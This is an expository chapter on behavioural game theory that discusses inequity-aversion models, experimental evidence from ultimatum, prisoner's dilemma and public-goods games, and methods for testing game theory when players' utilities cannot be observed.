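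In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested how the size of the stakes affects responses to low offers. The experiment took place in northeast India with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. The largest sum was worth around 200 days' wages. The researchers designed the experiment to produce many low offers because earlier studies had too few at high stakes to show how responders treat them. At higher stakes, responders were less likely to reject the same percentage of the sum, and rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose.

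One possible explanation is that resentment grows more slowly than the money does. Suppose the resentment a responder feels at accepting a 20% share is as bad as losing $20, whatever the total. They will reject $2 out of $10 but accept $80 out of $400.

Offers are much less sensitive to the stakes. Larney and colleagues combined 13 comparisons of ultimatum offers at different real stakes. The larger sum was typically $100 and ten times the smaller one. The average share offered was 0.017 standard deviations lower at the higher stakes, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.101 to 0.135. In Lisa Cameron's study in Indonesia, one of those combined, the largest sum was worth about three months' income, and proposers still didn't offer a significantly smaller share. Dictators did give a slightly smaller share at higher stakes, by 0.145 standard deviations.

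The meta-analysis didn't cover responders, so it doesn't conflict with the low rejection rates in India. Proposers who expected responders to accept less at high stakes could offer less, but they would also lose more if they were wrong. Larney and colleagues suggest that risk-averse proposers therefore keep their offers up. An analyst who considers only monetary payoffs may thus predict responders' choices quite well at very high stakes but still mispredict the offers they receive.

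### The prisoner's dilemma

In Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. If both players have α = β = 0.6, the defector's $5 is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, and the cooperator's $0 is worth 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3 to each player and mutual defection 1, because both players get the same sum.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
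|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Ann defects** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Defecting no longer dominates. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only once. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets −3 instead of 1.

The game now resembles the stag hunt, because disliking a lead makes cooperation possible. Ann should cooperate only if she thinks Ben has at least an 80% chance of cooperating, since by cooperating she gains 1 if he does too and loses 4 if he doesn't. A stronger dislike of being behind makes cooperation riskier, so raising α to 2 would increase the required chance to about 92%.

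Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players have a β of at least 0.4. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt used, 40% of people have a β that high, so only 16% of randomly matched pairs would qualify. If Ben can see Ann's choice before making his own, only he needs a high β. Ann then cooperates even if she is selfish, because Ben will respond by cooperating and she will earn $3 instead of $1. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who moved simultaneously.

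Other ways of caring about the opponent's money turn the same table into different games. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) gives each player a utility equal to their own money plus a fraction of the other player's. If that fraction is 0.4, Ann's utility against a cooperator is 5 if she defects and 4.2 if she cooperates, so she defects. Against a defector, her utility is 1.4 if she defects and 2 if she cooperates, so she cooperates. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, one player cooperates and the other defects. If the fraction is above two-thirds, cooperating dominates. An analyst who knows only that the players care about each other's money can't tell which of these games they are playing.

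Altruism can also produce two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, if the loss from cooperating with a defector is larger than the gain from defecting against a cooperator. With payoffs of $5, $4, $2 and $0, for example, a fraction of 0.4 makes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection equilibria. Hashidate proves that this can happen even when players know only their own altruism and have correct beliefs about how altruism varies among people. Two equally generous groups could then behave differently because members of one expect each other to cooperate and members of the other expect each other to defect.

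### When one selfish player is enough

People who reject unfair offers in an ultimatum game can look completely selfish in a market. In an experiment in four countries, Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete to make the best offer to one responder. After five or six rounds, the responder received the whole sum.

Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this result whatever the players' values of α and β. In groups of more than two, the model averages a player's comparisons with each of the others. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only proposers, with $100 to share, and Ben offers the responder $60. If Ann lets Ben win, she gets nothing and is behind both of the others, which is worth −50 to her if α = 1 and β = 0.6. If she offers $61, she keeps $39 and moves ahead of Ben, which is worth about 16. She can't prevent inequality, so she would rather be ahead of Ben than behind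 him. Ben reasons the same way, and they outbid each other until the responder gets everything.

Players who share the benefits of a common fund can also become more selfish over time. In one version, four people each decide how much to contribute, and every dollar contributed pays 40 cents to each of the four. A contributor loses 60 cents on each dollar, although the group as a whole gains 60 cents. In the studies Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round. Many of them may have disliked inequality but still contributed nothing, because anyone who contributes alone ends up with less than everyone else.

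The result changes if people can pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, about 80% of people contributed everything in the final round when punishment was available. Without it, most of the same people contributed almost nothing. Players who cared only about money would never pay to punish anyone in the last round, so they would have no reason to contribute. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a single player who strongly dislikes earning less than others can make the threat of punishment credible. Predictions based only on monetary payoffs are therefore roughly right for the game without punishment but wrong for the game with it, even if the players' preferences are the same in both.

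### Estimates of α and β

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The mean α was 0.467 and the mean β was 0.331. There is a 95% probability that the true mean of α lies between 0.302 and 0.642. A responder with the mean α would reject offers below about 24% of the money being divided.

However, a person with the mean β would still defect in Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a cooperator would be worth 5 − 0.331 × 5 = 3.35, which is more than the 3 from cooperating. This person's utility would also keep rising as their share of a fixed sum grew past half. Mutual cooperation and non-monotonic utility therefore require people who dislike being ahead more than the average person does.

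Newer estimates raise more doubts about β. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) uses data from a 2024 experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. The average participant in that experiment had a positive α and a β of zero, though some individuals differed, and the average β was nonzero in another 2024 experiment. The evidence that people dislike being behind is stronger than the evidence that they dislike being ahead.

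Van Leeuwen and Alger's model also includes a moral concern, κ, the weight a person puts on what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe show that morality alone doesn't make anyone reject a positive offer in this model. But if α is positive, morality can raise the share a person demands, because they put less weight on the money they actually receive but still resent being behind just as much. If utility is linear in money, the threshold becomes α/(1 − κ + 2α). For someone with α = 0.5, increasing κ from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 25% to 33%, provided they would offer at least that much themselves.

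Some people who reject low offers give generously in dictator games, while others give nothing. The generous ones may combine strong moral concern with a little resentment, and the others may be mainly resentful. Rejecting an unfair offer is therefore not a reliable sign that someone would treat others fairly.

### Intentions and reputation

A responder may object to the proposer's intentions rather than the inequality. Suppose a proposer keeps $8 and offers $2. A responder with α = 1 rejects this offer whatever else the proposer could have done, because accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4. A responder who cares about intentions might reject it if the proposer could have offered $5, but accept it if the only alternative was to offer nothing.

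In 1993, Matthew Rabin proposed a theory in which people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are hostile. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out of their formula to keep it simple. We can replace the sums of money in a payoff table with the utilities from their formula, then solve the game as usual. In Rabin's theory, the value of an outcome depends on what a player believes the other was trying to do, so we can't put a fixed number in that outcome's cell of the table.

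Even a selfish person may reject money to build a reputation. Someone who will face the same proposer again might refuse $2 now to get $4 in every later round. Experimenters can remove this incentive by having strangers play once, and Fehr and Schmidt mostly rely on results from final rounds for the same reason. Even anonymous players may still want others to see them as generous.

### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's model

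Fehr and Schmidt chose values of α and β to match ultimatum experiments and then checked whether the same values could explain markets and contributions to a common fund. Shaked (2005) attacked this part of their work in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*. Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the same work in *Experimental economics* as a case study of how the field could become more rigorous.

Results from the ultimatum game are consistent with a wide range of values for α and β. In the model, a proposer who offers half must have a β above 0.5, but the offer doesn't distinguish 0.55 from 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt gave 40% of people a β of 0.6, the minimum that their explanation of the punishment experiment requires. They also assumed that the people who most dislike being behind (high α) are the ones who most dislike being ahead (high β). An ultimatum game can't show this if each person plays only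 one role, because responders reveal only α and proposers only β.

Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt changed the distribution in three later papers on employment contracts.

| 1999 distribution | Later distribution |
|---|---|
| 30% with α = 0, β = 0 | 60% with α = 0, β = 0 |
| 30% with α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 40% with α = 2, β = 0.6 |
| 30% with α = 1, β = 0.6 | |
| 10% with α = 4, β = 0.6 | |

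In the ultimatum game, the 1999 distribution implies that 70% of responders reject a 20% offer, while the later one implies that 40% do. Under the later distribution, a selfish proposer would keep 60% of the sum on average whether they offered 40% or almost nothing, yet real proposers hardly ever offer so little.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed their distribution of α and β was the only possible one, and that their 1999 paper had called the comparison a first and "rather crude" test. In the three later papers they used two types of people, because four made the games too tedious to solve, and they kept the same two types throughout. They used the model in those papers to interpret the results, not to test the model. One of the model's predictions, that employers do better by promising a voluntary bonus than by paying a generous wage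 in advance, holds for any distribution of α and β.

The critics also objected that the high contributions in the punishment experiment came from groups whose members stayed together, and groups of strangers contributed less. Fehr and Schmidt answered that their model allows any level of contributions when enough people are willing to punish. That removes the contradiction, but it also makes the high contributions only a weak test of the model.

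Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behaviour through social norms. In their view, people bring norms into the laboratory, and the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. If the norm leads to behaviour close to a Nash equilibrium, it persists. Otherwise, people gradually learn to play an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt object that this account can explain almost anything, because any division of the money can be a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game.

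Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, also defended the research on preferences about other people's money. Binmore and Shaked's rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, argued that neither reply had disputed any of their facts. The rejoinder cited the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which slightly less than half of inexperienced players defect, but about 90% do after ten or so trials. This rise in defection fits the idea that people learn to maximise their money, but it also fits Fehr and Schmidt's model, because people who would cooperate with other cooperators should stop once they have met enough defectors.

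Having the same people play several games is a more direct test, because it doesn't require guessing how α and β vary together. When experimenters did this with an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, the model predicted the group's behaviour fairly well but was less successful for individuals. α and β are therefore more reliable for predicting how often people will reject an offer or cooperate than for inferring one person's payoffs in another game from their choices in an ultimatum game.

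## Testing game theory when utilities cannot be observed

An experimenter who pays people in money controls how much they can win, but not how much they value it. When play differs from the Nash equilibrium calculated from the monetary payoffs, the theory of how people play may be wrong, or the amounts of money may not represent the players' utilities. The experiment tests both hypotheses together, so a failed prediction alone does not show which is wrong.

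### Five assumptions in one experiment

In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) argues that most claims to have refuted game theory in the laboratory are premature for this reason. His main example is a small ultimatum game. The proposer can split the money equally, which ends the game, or offer the responder 10%. The responder can then accept the 10% or reject it and leave both players with nothing.

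Early experimenters predicted that the proposer would offer 10% and the responder would accept. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium for players who care only about their own money. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan must be the best one from every point the game could reach, which rules out empty threats. The prediction needs five assumptions:

1. The responder prefers 10% to rejecting the offer.
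2. The responder acts on that preference.
3. The proposer knows both of these things, or is confident enough of them.
4. The proposer prefers keeping 90% to an equal split.
5. The proposer acts on what they know and prefer.

If a proposer offers half, at least one of the assumptions is false. The first is an obvious candidate, because many responders reject small offers.

Each player can rank the three possible results in six ways, ignoring ties, so the same rules and sums of money could describe 36 different games. Suppose the responder would rather reject 10% than accept it, and the proposer knows this. Offering half is then the subgame-perfect choice for any proposer who prefers half to nothing, so the equal offers that seemed to refute the theory would support it.

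Weibull expects some predictions to fail even with correct payoffs. He thinks most people would play the subgame-perfect equilibrium in a game this simple if everyone knew everyone's preferences, but he expects failures in slightly harder games. In one such game, people choose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize, with ties broken by a fair draw. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero, but newspaper readers who played the game chose a wide range of numbers, and zero never won. Curved utility can't explain this, because each player gets either the prize or nothing. Some readers had worked out the equilibrium but chose a higher number because they correctly expected others not to play it.

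### Paying people in lottery tickets

Experimenters can try to make the shape of the utility function irrelevant. Cedric Smith proposed a way to do this in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, who had the same idea independently, used it in a bargaining experiment in 1979. Players earn lottery tickets instead of money. Someone with n tickets out of 100 has an n% chance of a large prize H, and otherwise gets a small prize L. Their expected utility is

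(n/100) × u(H) + (1 − n/100) × u(L) = u(L) + (n/100) × [u(H) − u(L)].

Since u(H) and u(L) are fixed, this is a straight line in n, whatever the shape of u. The line slopes upwards if the player prefers H to L.

In a game, the number of tickets is often uncertain too. If an action earns m tickets with probability p and n tickets otherwise, the overall chance of winning H is [p × m + (1 − p) × n]/100. This is the expected number of tickets divided by 100, so the player should choose the action that earns the most tickets on average.

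For example, the player with square-root utility preferred a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose the safe action instead gives 40 tickets and the risky one gives an even chance of 100 tickets or none, where each ticket adds a 1% chance of winning a single $100 prize. The safe action now has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the risky one 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the same player chooses the risky action.

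The method works only if people prefer a higher chance of the larger prize and reduce compound lotteries, which means treating a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. Expected-utility maximisers do both. Someone who instead treats tickets like money, and values the second 50 less than the first 50, will still avoid risk.

### Do tickets make people risk neutral?

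In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, 1995), one group chose between lotteries and priced them with payoffs in money, and another group did the same with payoffs in tickets. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The difference grew when people could easily look up the expected values, so difficulty with arithmetic is not a good explanation for it. After the final version appeared in 1999, most experimenters stopped paying subjects in tickets.

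Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing risk neutral preferences with binary lotteries*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their participants were generally risk averse over money, and paying them in lottery tickets moved them towards risk neutrality by a statistically significant amount. In *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (2012), the same researchers tested whether people treat a compound lottery like the equivalent single-stage lottery. They found no violations among people who made only one choice, but most experiments with games ask participants to make many.

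Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people in Heidelberg two tasks in which each ticket added one percentage point to the chance of winning €5. One was Holt and Laury's menu, with tickets in place of money. In the other, people chose one of four options, ranging from 38 tickets for certain to an even chance of 84 or none. The best choice was an even chance of 72 or 16 tickets, which had the highest average, 44.

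| Behaviour | Holt and Laury's menu | Four coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 74% | 58% |
| Risk neutral | 17% | 34% |
| Risk seeking | 9% | 8% |

If the method had worked, everyone would have been risk neutral in both tasks. Only 11 of the 110 people who completed the menu without switching back and forth were. Their choices on the menu also looked much like those of 947 people whom the same laboratory had paid in money.

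The three tests differ on whether tickets help slightly, do nothing or make matters worse, but none of them supports assuming that players paid in tickets are risk neutral. Goeree and colleagues' estimate of r = 0.42 for Ochs's ticket-paid games also casts doubt on that assumption, but it is weaker evidence because it depends on their theory of play. The lottery tasks had no opponent, so a wrong theory of how people respond to opponents couldn't have affected their results.

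Oechssler and Sofianos describe a more promising method, paying people the average result of many repetitions of the same decision. The average of 50 coin tosses that each pay $100 or nothing is usually close to $50. A person with square-root utility values that average payment at about $49.75, compared with $25 for a single toss. When experimenters paid people this way, bids in auctions moved much closer to the risk-neutral equilibrium, and most people made risk-neutral choices on a lottery menu.

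### Measuring utility separately

Researchers can also accept that players are risk averse, measure their risk aversion in a separate task, and use the result to predict how they will play the game. For example, Goeree and colleagues used lottery choices to predict play in Game 4.

Even a rough measurement of risk aversion can be useful. In Ochs's game with a top prize of 9, the equilibrium probability of Right is 90% if Ann is risk neutral, 82% with the r of 0.31 estimated from the lottery choices, and 77% with the r of 0.44 estimated from Game 4 itself. The last two predictions are closer to each other than either is to the risk-neutral prediction.

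A bigger problem is that the format of the task can change the measurement. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. A researcher who measures r with a list may therefore underestimate how cautious players will be in a single decision.

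An r estimated from lotteries also doesn't measure how players value each other's money. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) measured that too by asking people about the possible results of a game, such as $5 for themselves and $10 for the other player. As with the holiday in Bangkok, he found each result's utility by offering a gamble between a better result and a worse one, and finding the chance of the better result that made the gamble as good to the person as the result itself. He also asked what people expected their opponents to do and prefer.

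Some apparent failures of game theory then disappeared. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. If both care only about their own money, the first player should take it at once. In a version where the pot grew quickly, many people passed. Some of them preferred to let the other player take a much larger sum next turn, even at some cost to themselves. Selfish players passed because they correctly expected to meet such people. When the pot grew more slowly, fewer players were generous, and selfish ones took the money immediately.

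Using players' own utilities as payoffs explained less of the behavior in the prisoner's dilemma. About half of the people who cooperated were making the best choice given their own utilities and beliefs. Many of the others cooperated even though defecting was their dominant strategy under the utilities they had reported. Healy's method assumes that people care only about who gets how much, so someone who cooperates because they value the act itself would look irrational.

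Asking so many questions could change how people play, but Healy found no such effect in seven of his eight games. People might also misreport their preferences if they think opponents will see the answers. In a 2016 experiment by Christoph Brunner and colleagues, opponents saw each other's rankings of the outcomes. Nash equilibrium play became more common, and the researchers found no sign of misreporting.

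A player's preferences may also depend on the other player's. Weibull imagines two people who are each willing to share money only with someone who would share with them. The same rules and prizes are then consistent with two different games, one between generous players and one between selfish players. He also imagines a younger sibling who wants whatever the older one wants, and an older sibling who always wants something different from the younger. These two may have no stable set of preferences, in which case there would be no payoff table to measure.

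### Should experimenters always pay?

In *Experimental methods*, Uri Gneezy (2026) argues that experimental economists have come to treat payment almost as a religious duty. The journal *Experimental Economics* considers only experiments with incentives. One justification for paying participants is induced-value theory, which holds that monetary rewards let an experimenter choose what participants value. Gneezy objects that participants already have their own motives, which payment adds to and can interact with.

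Small payments can reduce effort, as Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in Haifa, and large ones can make people perform badly under pressure. Gneezy warns that complicated payment schemes can confuse people and give worse results than a simple unpaid question. This is a particular concern when people are paid in lottery tickets, which add another layer of chance to every decision.

He doesn't want to abandon payment. He notes that 61% of economics experiments replicate, compared with 36% in psychology, and thinks economists' stricter methods are probably responsible. Holt and Laury also found that people making imaginary choices at high stakes greatly underestimated how careful they would be with real money, so an unpaid experiment on risk could replace one wrong payoff table with another. Payment seems most useful when the stakes themselves affect the behaviour under study, and least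 useful when the experimenter wants to observe people's existing motives.

### Predictions that don't depend on curvature

Some predictions hold for every utility function that rises with money, so an experimenter can test them without knowing anyone's r. One is that Ann plays Up half the time in Ochs's game, so risk aversion can't explain why people in her role played it more often when her top prize was large.

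A player who cares about the opponent's money could still violate such a prediction. Duffy and colleagues avoided this problem by using a computer as the opponent. People who cooperated after the computer began punishing them permanently could not have been trying to help another player, so a mistake is a much more likely explanation than an unusual utility function.

However, this approach covers few predictions. In games with mixed strategies and in first-price sealed-bid auctions, most of the interesting numerical predictions depend on the curvature of the utility function.

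*The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013) describes an approach that assumes even less about preferences. It tests whether any payoff table could explain the observed behaviour. Suppose Ann always plays Up and Ben always plays Left. Many payoff tables make this an equilibrium. The experimenter then removes Ann's other action, so Ben knows that she will play Up. If he switches to Right, he must like Right at least as much as Left against Up. His earlier choice implies the reverse, so a payoff table can fit both observations only if it makes him indifferent between Left and Right against Up, even if the payoffs include altruism or spite.

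This test requires Ben's preferences to stay the same when Ann loses an option. They may change if he cares about her intentions. Weibull cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered.

### Do payoffs only summarise choices?

According to the economist Ken Binmore, a player who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, explains and criticises his argument. Binmore constructs Ann's payoffs by asking what she would do if she knew Ben's choice. If she would defect whether Ben cooperates or defects, we give defecting a higher payoff than cooperating in both cases. To be consistent, Ann must then also defect when she doesn't know his choice, so if she cooperates, on Binmore's account we assigned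 her the wrong payoffs.

On this view, which economists call revealed preference, Ann's utilities only describe what she would choose and don't cause her choice. This is a good reply to the claim that sympathy makes cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma. If Ann's sympathy for Ben affects what she would choose, her payoffs should already include it.

Lehtinen agrees that a rational player defects in a true prisoner's dilemma, but denies that this is true by definition. Ann doesn't know Ben's action when she chooses, so her payoffs have to come from choices she would make outside the game. Her play might then be inconsistent with those payoffs. Many of Healy's participants seem to have played this way, although a defender of Binmore could reply that these participants valued cooperation itself and that Healy had measured the wrong payoffs.

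Choices within a game can also mislead us about preferences. In an example Lehtinen takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth.

| Result | Darcy | Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't propose | 2 | 2 |
| He proposes and she accepts | 3 | 1 |
| He proposes and she refuses | 1 | 3 |

Darcy would most like to marry Elizabeth, but he doesn't propose because he knows she would refuse. An observer who sees only his silence might conclude that he prefers to stay single. None of his choices could reveal that he prefers marriage, because she would have to choose it too.

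The most serious objection is that payoffs chosen to fit behaviour can explain any behaviour. If we say that Ann likes every outcome equally, whatever she does is a best response. Binmore raises the same problem in a debate about backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first. He writes that any behaviour is consistent with backward induction "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the ...".

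*Why is behavioral game theory a game for economists?* (Nagatsu and Lisciandra, 2021) notes that this problem is worse for games than for individual gambles, because a game has more assumptions that could be wrong. Nagatsu and Lisciandra follow the philosopher Francesco Guala in answering that researchers can justify changing the payoffs if the change captures a stable pattern in people's choices. How a payoff is defined then matters less than whether payoffs inferred in one situation predict choices in another.

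### Carrying payoffs from one game to another

Ochs's game shows how easily an analyst can invent payoffs to fit the data, and how to detect this. We can keep ordinary Nash equilibrium and still explain why players in Ann's role played Up 56% of the time when her top prize was 4, by assuming that Ben enjoys winning with Left 27% more than winning the same prize with Right. He is then indifferent between Left and Right when Ann plays Up 56% of the time, since 0.56 × 1 ≈ 0.44 × 1.27, so the predicted frequency matches the observed one.

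But Ben's prizes were the same when Ann's top prize was 1. If he also enjoyed winning with Left more in that version, Ann should again have played Up 56% of the time, but people in her role played it about half the time. We could make the invented payoff fit both games only by giving Ben a new preference for each one, and then it would predict nothing.

A single r is easier to test because it leaves less room for adjustment. If people in Ben's role play Right 75% of the time when Ann's top prize is 9, an equilibrium with r = 0.5 fits exactly. The same r predicts 67% when the prize is 4. If people play Right 80% of the time in that game, r would have to be zero there, so a utility function with a single r cannot explain both games.

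A researcher testing the theory should therefore choose a utility function with few parameters, set their values before seeing the new results, and keep them the same across games. The researcher should also set the amount of noise in advance, because a large allowance for players' mistakes can hide a wrong utility function. Weibull adds that the permitted utility functions must rule out some possible results, because otherwise the theory can't fail the test.

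Several findings on risk aversion come close to this standard. Goeree and colleagues' estimate of r from lotteries predicted behavior in a game, and Külpmann and Kuzmics used parameters estimated from other people and other games. Goeree and Holt also estimated an r of 0.44 from 37 games that people played only once, the same value as in Game 4. That agreement is encouraging, but both values were fitted to data, and a prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence.

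Binmore applies a similar standard to preferences about other people's money. He argues that a utility function that includes others' welfare is of little use if it can't predict how people will play in future or in other games. For example, a function fitted to first-time players of the prisoner's dilemma may fail to predict their play once they have experience. But his own explanation, based on social norms, needs to meet the same standard. A researcher would have to say in advance which norm a new game will trigger and how quickly people will abandon it.
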